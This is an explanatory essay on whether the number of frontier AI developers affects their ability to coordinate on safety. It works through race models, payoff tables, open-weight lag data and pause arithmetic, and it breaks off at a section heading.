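# The number of AI developers and whether they can coordinate

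## Why is the number of AI developers thought to matter for coordination?

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the most capable level in the world. In late 2026 there are only a few, mostly American companies, and they compete for customers, investors and staff. Many people who worry about the risks of advanced AI would like these developers to coordinate, meaning that they all follow a rule, such as a safety standard or a limit on the pace of development, even though each might gain by being the only one to break it.

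Much writing on the subject rests on the few-projects assumption, the belief that only a handful of organisations will be able to build the most advanced AI. Writers usually draw a comforting inference from it: the fewer the parties, the easier the agreement. The economists Naudé and Dimitri, in *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy*, call it "a positive conclusion" that the number of competing teams will probably never be very large. Their reason is that more teams make it harder to keep an advanced AI in line with human welfare, which is also the lesson usually taken from an earlier race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. (A race model is a mathematical model in which developers trade safety against the chance of finishing first.)

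Arithmetic also suggests that coordination is harder with more developers. If every developer has to watch every other, the number of pairs to monitor is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is three for three developers and 45 for ten. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is about 86% with three developers and 60% with ten.

Still, the inference combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that a small number of developers is sufficient for coordination. Two or three developers who would all gain from an agreement but cannot keep one are a counterexample. The second is that a small number is necessary. This is false if someone can hold many developers to one rule, for instance through the few firms that supply AI chips. Even if both claims are false, removing one developer could still help a little, other things being equal,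 though how much this matters depends on those other conditions.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Coordination can fail with only two parties. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. Suppose that developers A and B each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back for more safety work or to race ahead. In the invented results below, higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

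| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets a payoff of 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

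The bottom right cell is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. A developer that held back on its own would drop from 2 to 1. The top left cell is not an equilibrium, because either developer could go from 3 to 4 by no longer holding back. Meeting beforehand does not help by itself, because a promise to hold back doesn't change the numbers in the table.

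If this table describes the AI industry, having a small number of developers is not enough for them to coordinate, since even two can race. But whether the table does describe the industry is a factual question. A developer may not rate winning a reckless race at 4 if it expects such a race to end in disaster for itself as well.

### What else coordination depends on

Coordinability is how easily a given set of developers can agree on a common course of action and keep to it. Changing the numbers in the table shows what coordinability may depend on besides the number of developers.

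The first change is a smaller gain from cheating. The reward for racing against a rival that holds back falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because customers distrust a rushed product. Mutual restraint, the top left cell, becomes a Nash equilibrium because neither developer gains by racing if the other holds back. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too. Each developer therefore still needs some confidence that the other will hold back, because holding back alone yields only 1.

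The next case restores the 4 and adds a penalty of 2 for anyone caught racing. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, racing yields on average 4 − 2*p* against a rival that holds back and 2 − 2*p* against one that races. Holding back yields 3 and 1, so it is the better choice in both cases once *p* is above one half. Both detection and a large enough penalty are needed. If the penalty is below 1, racing remains the better choice even when detection is certain. Detection is difficult in AI because a company can train a model in its own data centre without showing it to anyone.

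Developers outside an agreement create a different problem. Suppose a third developer overtakes A and B while they hold back, which reduces the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 1.5 for each of them. A and B would then be better off if they both raced, which is worth 2 to each. Inspectors and fines could still force them to keep an agreement to hold back, but A and B would have no reason to sign it.

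Finally, the agreement may be illegal. Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids many deals in which rivals restrict what they produce, regardless of how many firms are involved.

The number of developers affects coordination partly through these factors. Each additional developer is one more to monitor and one more that might cheat, but if it joins, there is also one fewer outsider. These factors can also change while the number stays the same. Two rivals competing for a single large prize may have far more to gain from cheating than ten firms with similar products and steady customers.

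### Reasons for expecting few developers

Cost is the most obvious limit on the number of AI developers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI developers have announced investments of hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres. Few organisations can raise that much money.

Naudé and Dimitri give a theoretical reason. They model the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains as people do, as an all-pay contest: every team pays to take part and only the winner collects. Set the prize at 1. A team that invests *x*, while its rivals together invest *y*, wins with probability

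*a* · *x* / (*b* + *x* + *y*),

where *a* is the best chance its technology could ever give it and *b* measures how hard the research is. Each unit of investment costs *c*. The team wants above all to win, and so it invests as much as it can without expecting a loss. It breaks even when *b* + *x* + *y* equals *a*/*c*. In other words, it can bear a total investment, its own and its rivals' together, of up to *a*/*c* − *b*.

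The team that can bear the highest total investment drives everyone else out. For example, if two teams both have *b* = 2 and *c* = 0.1, and *a* is 0.8 for the stronger team and 0.7 for the weaker, the stronger can bear a total of 6 and the weaker 5. In equilibrium, the stronger team invests 6, wins with probability 0.6 and breaks even. The weaker team stays out because it would lose money on any investment.

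Read literally, the model predicts that only one team will compete, unless several are exactly tied. Naudé and Dimitri conclude more loosely that only the most competitive teams will take part. Even that depends on the leader's goal. If the stronger team in the example cares about profit rather than winning, it would invest only 2 when unopposed, which leaves room for a rival. In equilibrium, both teams then compete, with the stronger investing about 0.9 and the weaker, which still wants to win, about 4.1. The basic model also gives a loser nothing, whereas real companies earn money from AI models that have never ranked first. The model is a decent argument that few teams will compete, but it doesn't show whether those teams could agree on anything, because they choose only how much to invest.

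A count of AGI projects seems at first to suggest the opposite. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) tried to list every active AGI project in the world for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and found 72 in 37 countries. The institute's 2017 survey had listed 45 in 30 countries, but most of the increase came from better searching. With the wider search, they identified 70 projects that had been active in 2017, of which 57 were still active in 2020.

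The researchers used only public information: the AGI field's journal and conference proceedings, web and scholarly searches, the company database Crunchbase, the code-hosting site GitHub, and tips from readers of the earlier survey. They searched mostly in English, did most of the work between June and September 2020, and regard their count of 72 projects as a lower bound. They excluded many projects that announced a focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it.

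The survey counted 72 projects that were trying to build AGI, but the few-projects assumption concerns those able to build it, so the count does not refute the assumption. The largest projects had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest. The survey also suggests that it is hard to identify the able projects in advance. Two of its four largest projects were DeepMind and OpenAI, but the other two were brain-research projects in Lausanne, neither of which has a model in today's rankings. Anthropic, whose model led the field in November 2026, is not in the survey because it was not founded until 2021.

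Fitzgerald and colleagues were fairly hopeful about cooperation on safety despite the large number of projects. They pointed to the projects' partly shared goals, their concentration in the United States and allied countries, and the staff and parent organisations that many of them had in common.

### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

Three companies lead by overall score. The company Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every major model and combines the results into an index. Its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra above Google's new model on 18 November.

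This group's current membership is recent. Google returned to the top three at the end of September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), after more than seven months without a new proprietary model above its smaller "Flash" class. The new model scored 53, compared with 30 for the previous model in the same class.

A looser standard, counting every developer that can beat the overall leader at some economically important task, gives at least six developers. In late October another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on the index. But according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it came behind three other models on one test of office-type knowledge work: Meta's Muse Wonder, Grok 4.7 from Elon Musk's AI company, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot.

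Kimi also matters because it is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) can run or modify it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. The lag grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

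Other measurements are roughly similar. *Open-weight models*, a dated list of findings from the AI research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months. The gap looks wider for hacking skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier found a lag of four to seven months, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August.

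The measured gap between models depends a good deal on the choice of test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its index in October, and relied more on tests with private questions or answers, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. The choice of test can also change which model ranks higher. Kimi is well ahead of Ergo by Raschka's measure, but Ergo scored 65 and Kimi 59 on a set of tasks that Amazon (2026) took from its own businesses and kept out of training. The best closed model scored 85. Amazon chose those tasks and ran the test, so the result deserves some caution.

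All these lags are between public models. As Raschka points out, a company may have had a better model in private for months. Its rivals would then be further behind than they look.

### How the count grows with the length of a pause

Whether the relevant number of frontier developers is three, six, or more depends on what they are supposed to agree on, so no ranking can settle it. Suppose the leaders want to pause for a time *T* without anyone passing the level at which they stopped. Then every developer less than *T* behind has to hold back too. Developers further behind can continue at full speed, because they won't catch up before the pause ends. A longer pause therefore requires more developers to hold back.

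In an invented example with eight developers, A leads, B is 1 month behind A, C is 2, D 4, E 5, F 8, G 9 and H 14.

| Length of pause | Who must hold back | Parties | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | A, B, C | 3 | 3 |
| 6 months | A to E | 5 | 10 |
| 12 months | A to G | 7 | 21 |
| 18 months | A to H | 8 | 28 |

Within the same industry, the number of developers that need to coordinate may be three for one purpose and eight for another. Whether a refusal matters also depends on the purpose. A pause can last only as long as the nearest developer outside it takes to catch up. If developer D is four months behind and refuses to join a six-month pause, it will catch up after four months and lead for the last two. The others can foresee this, so without D they can plan a pause of four months at most.

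D would take longer to catch up if the leaders slowed down instead of pausing completely. Some leading companies proposed pacing in 2026, which means deliberately developing AI capabilities more slowly than is possible. A full pause is the extreme case. If the leaders continue at half speed while D goes on at full speed, D gains half a month on them every month and needs eight months to close its four-month gap. The leaders could therefore leave D out of a six-month agreement, because D wouldn't catch up before it ended.

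The calculation treats a lag as the time a follower needs to catch up, which is only roughly right. A lag measures how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current level. Followers may make the same progress faster, because they know that it can be done and sometimes how. They may also be slower, particularly if they have relied on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, because they will have no newer models to learn from once the leaders stop releasing them. If D moved at half the leaders' old pace, it would need eight months to catch up instead of four, even if the leaders made no further progress.

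With those reservations, the published lags roughly indicate how many developers a pause would need. On Raschka's figures, the leading closed developers could pause for two months without Moonshot or Amazon joining. A four-month pause would need Moonshot, a Chinese company that a purely American agreement wouldn't cover, and a seven-month pause would need Amazon too. If hacking ability were the only concern, the closed developers could pause for longer before the makers of open-weight models had to join, because the lag Barry reports is longer.

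Open weights also make it harder to count developers. Moonshot can decide not to train a successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it cannot take back the copies that others have downloaded. Anyone with enough compute and skill can keep improving the model, so none of them starts much further behind than Kimi is now. Beyond about three months, then, the parties to a pause include an uncounted number of others with the chips to continue the work, as well as the companies with well-known models.

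## Why would just two developers cut corners on safety?

The prisoner's dilemma in the last section uses invented payoffs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead derives the temptation to race from a few assumptions about skill, precautions and rivalry. In its model, a team that skimps on safety is more likely to finish first, but if it does, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster. The chance of disaster can be 50% with only two teams, though under other conditions five teams take every precaution.

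### How the model works

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be very powerful. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone, whatever precautions the losers took.

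A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse a team finds a rival's success than its own. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, and one with *e* = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The size of *µ*, the upper limit of capability, determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which seldom puts a weak team ahead of a strong one when capabilities range from 0 to 10. If they range from 0 to 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on the safety levels the teams choose.

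### Two teams that know nothing about their chances

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team might not know its own capability because, as Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013, AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

The teams are all in the same position, so we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same *s*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

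- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, however many rivals it has.
- Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, *se*. The benefit of the cut is therefore *εse*/*µ*.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now less likely to succeed by *ε*. The cost of the cut is *ε*/*n*.

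In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, so *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *µ* / (*en*).

If *µ* is at least *en*, this is 1 or more, and every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*).

Suppose there are two teams, with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1. If both were completely safe, each would win half the time and get an average payoff of 0.5. But a team that lowered its safety to 0.9 would win 59.5% of the time and get 0.9 × 0.595, or about 0.54. Its rival can reason the same way, so safety falls until both teams are at 0.5. A team that then cut its safety to 0.4 would again win 59.5% of the time, but its average payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. With both teams at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 50%, and each team's average payoff is half what it would be if both were completely safe.

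With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk is 80%. This is because each team wins only one time in five, instead of one time in two, and so is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. A small cut in safety is no more effective at winning the race than it is with two teams.

The formula uses the number of teams only multiplied by their enmity, *e*. Five teams with *e* = 0.4 therefore run the same 50% risk as two with *e* = 1, while two teams with *e* = 0.5 run no risk. An industry that shrank from five moderate rivals to two bitter ones could be as dangerous as before. Other researchers have since modeled changes in the number of firms differently. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, cites a model in which fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

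Enmity in this model, *e*, is the gap in value between winning and losing to a successful rival, divided by the gap between winning and a disaster. If a team values its own success at 1, a rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0, then *e* is 0.5. If the team comes to value a disaster at −1, the second gap doubles and *e* falls to 0.25. Two developers who detest each other may therefore still be careful if they fear a disaster enough.

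### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. Let *k* = *en* − *e* + 1. A team with capability *c* then chooses safety *c*/*k*, or complete safety if *c* is at least *k*. Weak teams cut corners because they are unlikely to win otherwise, while strong teams can afford to be careful. The risk of disaster is

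1 − *nµ* / ((*n* + 1)*k*) if *µ* is below *k*, and (*k*/*µ*)ⁿ / (*n* + 1) if it is not.

When everyone's capability is public, the result depends on the best team's lead over the second best (Δ). The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore be as safe as *s* = Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake. For example, with *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team would have to go below 0.2 to win, and it gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by losing. If the lead is at least as large as *e*, the leader takes every precaution.

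The average risk over all possible leads is 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when *µ* is below *e*. When *µ* is larger, it is the same expression plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ). The table gives the risk of disaster in two settings.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 6, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *µ* = 6, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
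| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Five teams are safer than two when *µ* = 6, *e* = 0.5 and teams know only their own capability. The risk is 0.5% with five teams and 2.1% with two. Each of the five is more willing to cut corners, doing so if its capability is below 3, whereas a team with a single rival does so only below 1.5. But the most capable team wins, so the winner cuts corners only if every team is below the threshold. The chance of that is 1 in 32 with five teams and 1 in 16 with two. The average risk in those cases is also lower with five teams, one sixth instead of one third. The advantage disappears when capability matters less. With *e* still at 0.5, two teams are safer than five once *µ* falls below about 3.8.

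Public information removes this advantage, because safety then depends on how close the best two teams are. When *µ* = 6, the average lead is 2 with two teams and 1 with five. The chance of a lead below 0.5, small enough to make the leader cut corners, rises from 16% to 35%.

In every version of the model, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. They then have no special reason to gamble because they are weak or to hurry because a rival is close behind. Knowing only one's own capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing everyone's, depending on the setting. For two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is zero when no capabilities are known, 56% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when all are public. As *µ* grows, however, private information becomes safer than public information, because a dangerous winner under private information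 requires every team to be weak, which becomes unlikely much faster than a close contest between the top two.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. The decisiveness of the race, *m*, measures how reliably a better score leads to victory. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* = 1 and 88% of the time if *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the same as the 2013 one.

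In their simulation with *µ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. Two rivals who know they are evenly matched have much to gain from a small cut in safety if it guarantees victory, but little if luck may still decide the winner. Even in highly decisive races, public information does not always add much risk. With these settings and no luck, the risk under the 2013 formulas is about 49% whether information is public or private.

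The Cold War provides examples of both dangers. In 1957 Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles without proving what they had. The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, publicly demonstrated what the Soviet Union could do when it was only slightly ahead, and it pushed the United States to rush its own satellite programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked four cases, one for each combination of secret or open and close or distant rivals, so the cases illustrate their model but hardly test it.

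AI companies are somewhere between the private and public cases. Anyone can test the models they release, but companies may keep better ones to themselves for months. If luck still plays a large part in who makes the next advance, it would probably be safer for companies to know more about each other, but the same knowledge could be dangerous near the end of a close race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, which suits AI because several companies may build dangerous systems. In the example with two ignorant teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, giving the loser's precautions as much weight as the winner's raises the risk from 50% to 75%. The risk rises because each team's own precautions now determine only part of the danger it faces, even when it wins.

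### Can a bigger disaster fail to deter?

A team in the 2013 model becomes more careful if it thinks a disaster would be worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about two players who are each deciding whether to be the first to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the leader collects its value, *V*. If the system is not safe, both players lose *D*. In the winner-takes-all version, the payoffs are

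leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however bad the disaster would be. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose.

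For example, suppose that deployment costs 8, the system has an 80% chance of being safe and each player would lose 100 in a disaster. The suicide region runs from a value of 10 to a value of 35. At a value of 20, the leader expects −12 and the follower −20, so each player would rather lead. If each would lose 200 in a disaster instead, the region runs from 10 to 60, so the greater danger only widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

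Tan infers that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would not slow the race by itself, and could even speed it up if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. In the example, a player that thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance sees an extra benefit of 10 in going first. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the system were worth nothing.

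The weakness of Tan's model is that it has no outcome in which both players wait. The choice is between leading and following, and the follower's payoff assumes that the other player deploys. If both could wait and get 0, neither would want to deploy for an expected −12 while the other held back. Tan defends the omission by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That may be a fair description of a race without an agreement, but it cannot show that an agreement would fail. Tan does say that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and prefers to change the payoffs by making the leader liable for unsafe deployment or by sharing the prize, which would remove the reason to go first if the split were equal.

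Tan also simplifies by assuming that both players would lose equally from a disaster and that their safety research progresses equally fast. The paper argues that the cancellation would also occur with more than two players. If so, the number of players does not cause the problem.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, do allow both sides to hold back. In their simplest model, two countries each choose once between a normal and an accelerated programme. If either accelerates, both face extra risk. Suppose that being first to AGI is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. Before counting the risk, accelerating alone then raises its expected payoff from 6 to 8. If the extra risk reduces each country's payoff by 1, the country that accelerates alone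 gets 7, which is still more than 6, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the reduction is 3, it gets only 5 and would do better to stay at the normal pace, provided that the other country does too. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium, so each country needs some assurance that the other will hold back.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post, makes the same point in terms of the probability of losing control of the AI. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is an equilibrium once the probability of losing control exceeds 10%. Tan's players ignore the size of the disaster because it threatens them whether they lead or follow, but its size can deter players who believe that mutual restraint would prevent the disaster.

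### What happens when teams can respond or make agreements

Each team in the 2013 model moves only once, so it cannot respond to what the others do. The teams also cannot talk beforehand or sign a contract. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, class the model as a static game. In their model, two firms can change speed or pause at any time, and restraint can be an equilibrium if the risk is high enough. Restraint is harder to sustain there when capabilities are hidden, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Secrecy may therefore make a race less dangerous when there is no agreement, but make an agreement harder to keep.

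People seem to respond to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose "Safe" and moved one step, or chose "Unsafe", moved one and a half steps and earned more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Many players chose Unsafe even when the maximum was 90%.

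The experimenters had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, as weak teams do in the 2013 model, but this effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The experiment shows that two players are enough for a good deal of recklessness, but it provides little evidence about how people treat a disaster that everyone would share, because the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk.

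Armstrong and colleagues wrote that agreements could let teams move away from the equilibrium. They suggested building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims, all of which could reduce enmity, and said that encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. The journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016), adds the condition that the results should first hold up in "more realistic models". The 50% risk for two teams is what the model predicts if they don't coordinate, so it isn't evidence that they can't.

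Suppose two teams have agreed on complete safety, again with *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 and no team knowing its capability. Each expects 0.5 if both keep the agreement, and could raise that to at most about 0.54 by lowering its own safety to 0.82. An average penalty of 0.05 would be enough to deter cheating. With five teams, each expects only 0.2 from the agreement and could get about 0.36 by cheating, so the average penalty would have to be more than three times as large. In this example, an agreement is easier to enforce with fewer teams, but even two teams need some penalty to keep them to it.

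## How much does risk change as developers are added or removed?

In the 2013 race model, a race among five teams can be much more dangerous than a race between two, or slightly safer, depending on settings that nobody knows how to measure. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses more concrete quantities, such as months of delay and shares of compute, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% when two frontier developers race and 75% when three do. A limit that binds all three at once reduces it to 6%.

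### What a lab gains by arriving a month earlier

Gan's race covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety research, chooses a share to spend on making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. A lab that spends a larger share on capability research reaches the end of the period sooner.

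Delay can reduce the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. In the main scenario, a year of this research cuts the hazard of every later model by about 64%. But a slower lab also spends more months running models that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, *V*, which is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, *H* (the monthly risk added up over the whole period). The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). If labs learned nothing from safety research, *V* would be negative in this scenario, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

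A lab that arrives a month earlier collects its payoff sooner, which is worth *r*, the monthly discount rate, and has a better chance of winning commercial leadership. If there is no catastrophe, every lab ends up with a business worth *B*, and one also wins leadership, worth *Π*. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by exp(*κ*), where *κ* measures how strongly the market rewards arriving first. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

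When *N* labs are tied, each has a 1/*N* chance of the prize, and arriving a month earlier adds about *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*² to that chance. This raises the lab's total expected payoff by a fraction *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *π* = *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

A lab that arrives earlier also raises the risk of a catastrophe, which would destroy all *N* businesses wherever it started. Gan assumes that each lab creates 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so a lab that arrives a month earlier raises the total hazard by *V*/*N*. This endangers every lab's business, but the early lab considers only the danger to its own, which is 1/*N* of the damage.

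A racing lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain, that is, when *V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives Gan's condition:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least the right-hand side. With three labs, *r* = 0.25% and *π* = 0.5, this threshold is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If the labs instead follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, the threshold is *r*, or 0.25%, because they all arrive together, so none improves its odds, and the rule reflects the danger to all of them.

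### Removing a competitor or adding a rule

In the main scenario, delay is worth more when the labs are moving faster, so a higher hurdle indicates a faster race.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
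| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Going from three racing labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points. Binding all three to a common rule lowers it by 69, about three times as much. Removing every rival would lower the risk as much as the rule does, because the formula also gives *V* = *r* when *N* = 1.

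A common rule is far weaker if it can delay arrival by at most a year. With three labs, such a rule leaves a 47% risk, only 6 points below the risk with two labs and no rule. The risks are close because risk in this scenario depends on the pace of takeoff, and a 30-month takeoff is hardly slower than a 28-month one. The large advantage of a common rule therefore comes from letting labs wait for years, which governments and investors might not allow.

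Removing one of five labs does not change the risk, because four labs already put all their non-safety compute into research and a fifth cannot push them to put in more.

Even with a research share of only 0.06%, each lab in month 69 has more compute for research than its entire original supply. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so by then each lab has nearly 2,900 times as much as it started with.

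### How much depends on the inputs

The 75% for three labs is an input to Gan's model, and the other percentages show what follows from it if the rest of the model is right. None of them is an estimate of the actual risk. Gan took the 75%, the 18 months and the number of companies from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan then assumed that three racing labs would spend half their compute on research and chose *κ* to produce that result.

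Gan finds that when three racing labs face a 25% risk, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The rule still removes most of the risk, but the reduction is 21 percentage points instead of 69. This setup fails if the takeoff at full speed would last less than about 13 months, because no value of *κ* then makes three labs choose a research share of 50%.

The reward for being first matters at least as much as the number of labs. If *κ* is half as large, three labs run a 49% risk, which is less than two labs run in the main scenario. If a head start earns no advantage, the risk with three labs is 12%. With five labs and no advantage, the hurdle would be 1.25% a month. Gan reports a 33% risk at a hurdle of 2.75%, so the risk with five labs would be between 12% and 33%, well below the risk with two labs in the main scenario.

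Requiring more safety research also lowers the risk, but racing limits the benefit because labs put all their remaining compute into capability research. If every lab has to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the risk with three labs falls to 54%, about what it would be with one fewer competitor. Gan uses this case to judge the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that sets no limit on speed. If the labs follow a common rule on pace as well as spending 25% on safety, the risk falls to 4%.

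The labs in Gan's model are also simpler than real companies. Each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, ignores revenue from customers during that time, and counts a catastrophe only as the loss of its own future business. Executives who also cared about their own survival would presumably be more careful.

### What one lab can achieve by holding back

Gan also fixes one lab's research share and lets its two rivals choose theirs.

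| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one lab holds back | Risk if all three labs have the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

If one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. For two milder limits, the shares are 28% and 30%. One lab's restraint is therefore useful, since it achieves nearly a third of the full effect, although a common rule does much more, as Gan concludes.

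The rivals in the table slow down a little, from 50% to between 35% and 46%. But Gan shows that, for small changes, rivals slow down in response only if *Π*/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2). Otherwise they speed up. With two labs, *N*(*N* − 2) is zero, so the rival slows down whatever the prize is worth. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times *B*, and with four, more than eight times.

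When one lab holds back, its rivals become more likely to win. A single remaining rival becomes the favourite and has more to lose from a catastrophe. If there are several rivals, each still has only a modest chance of winning, though a better one than before. In this respect, having fewer labs makes restraint easier, because the others are more likely to follow when one lab holds back.

### Why publishing everything would slow the labs down

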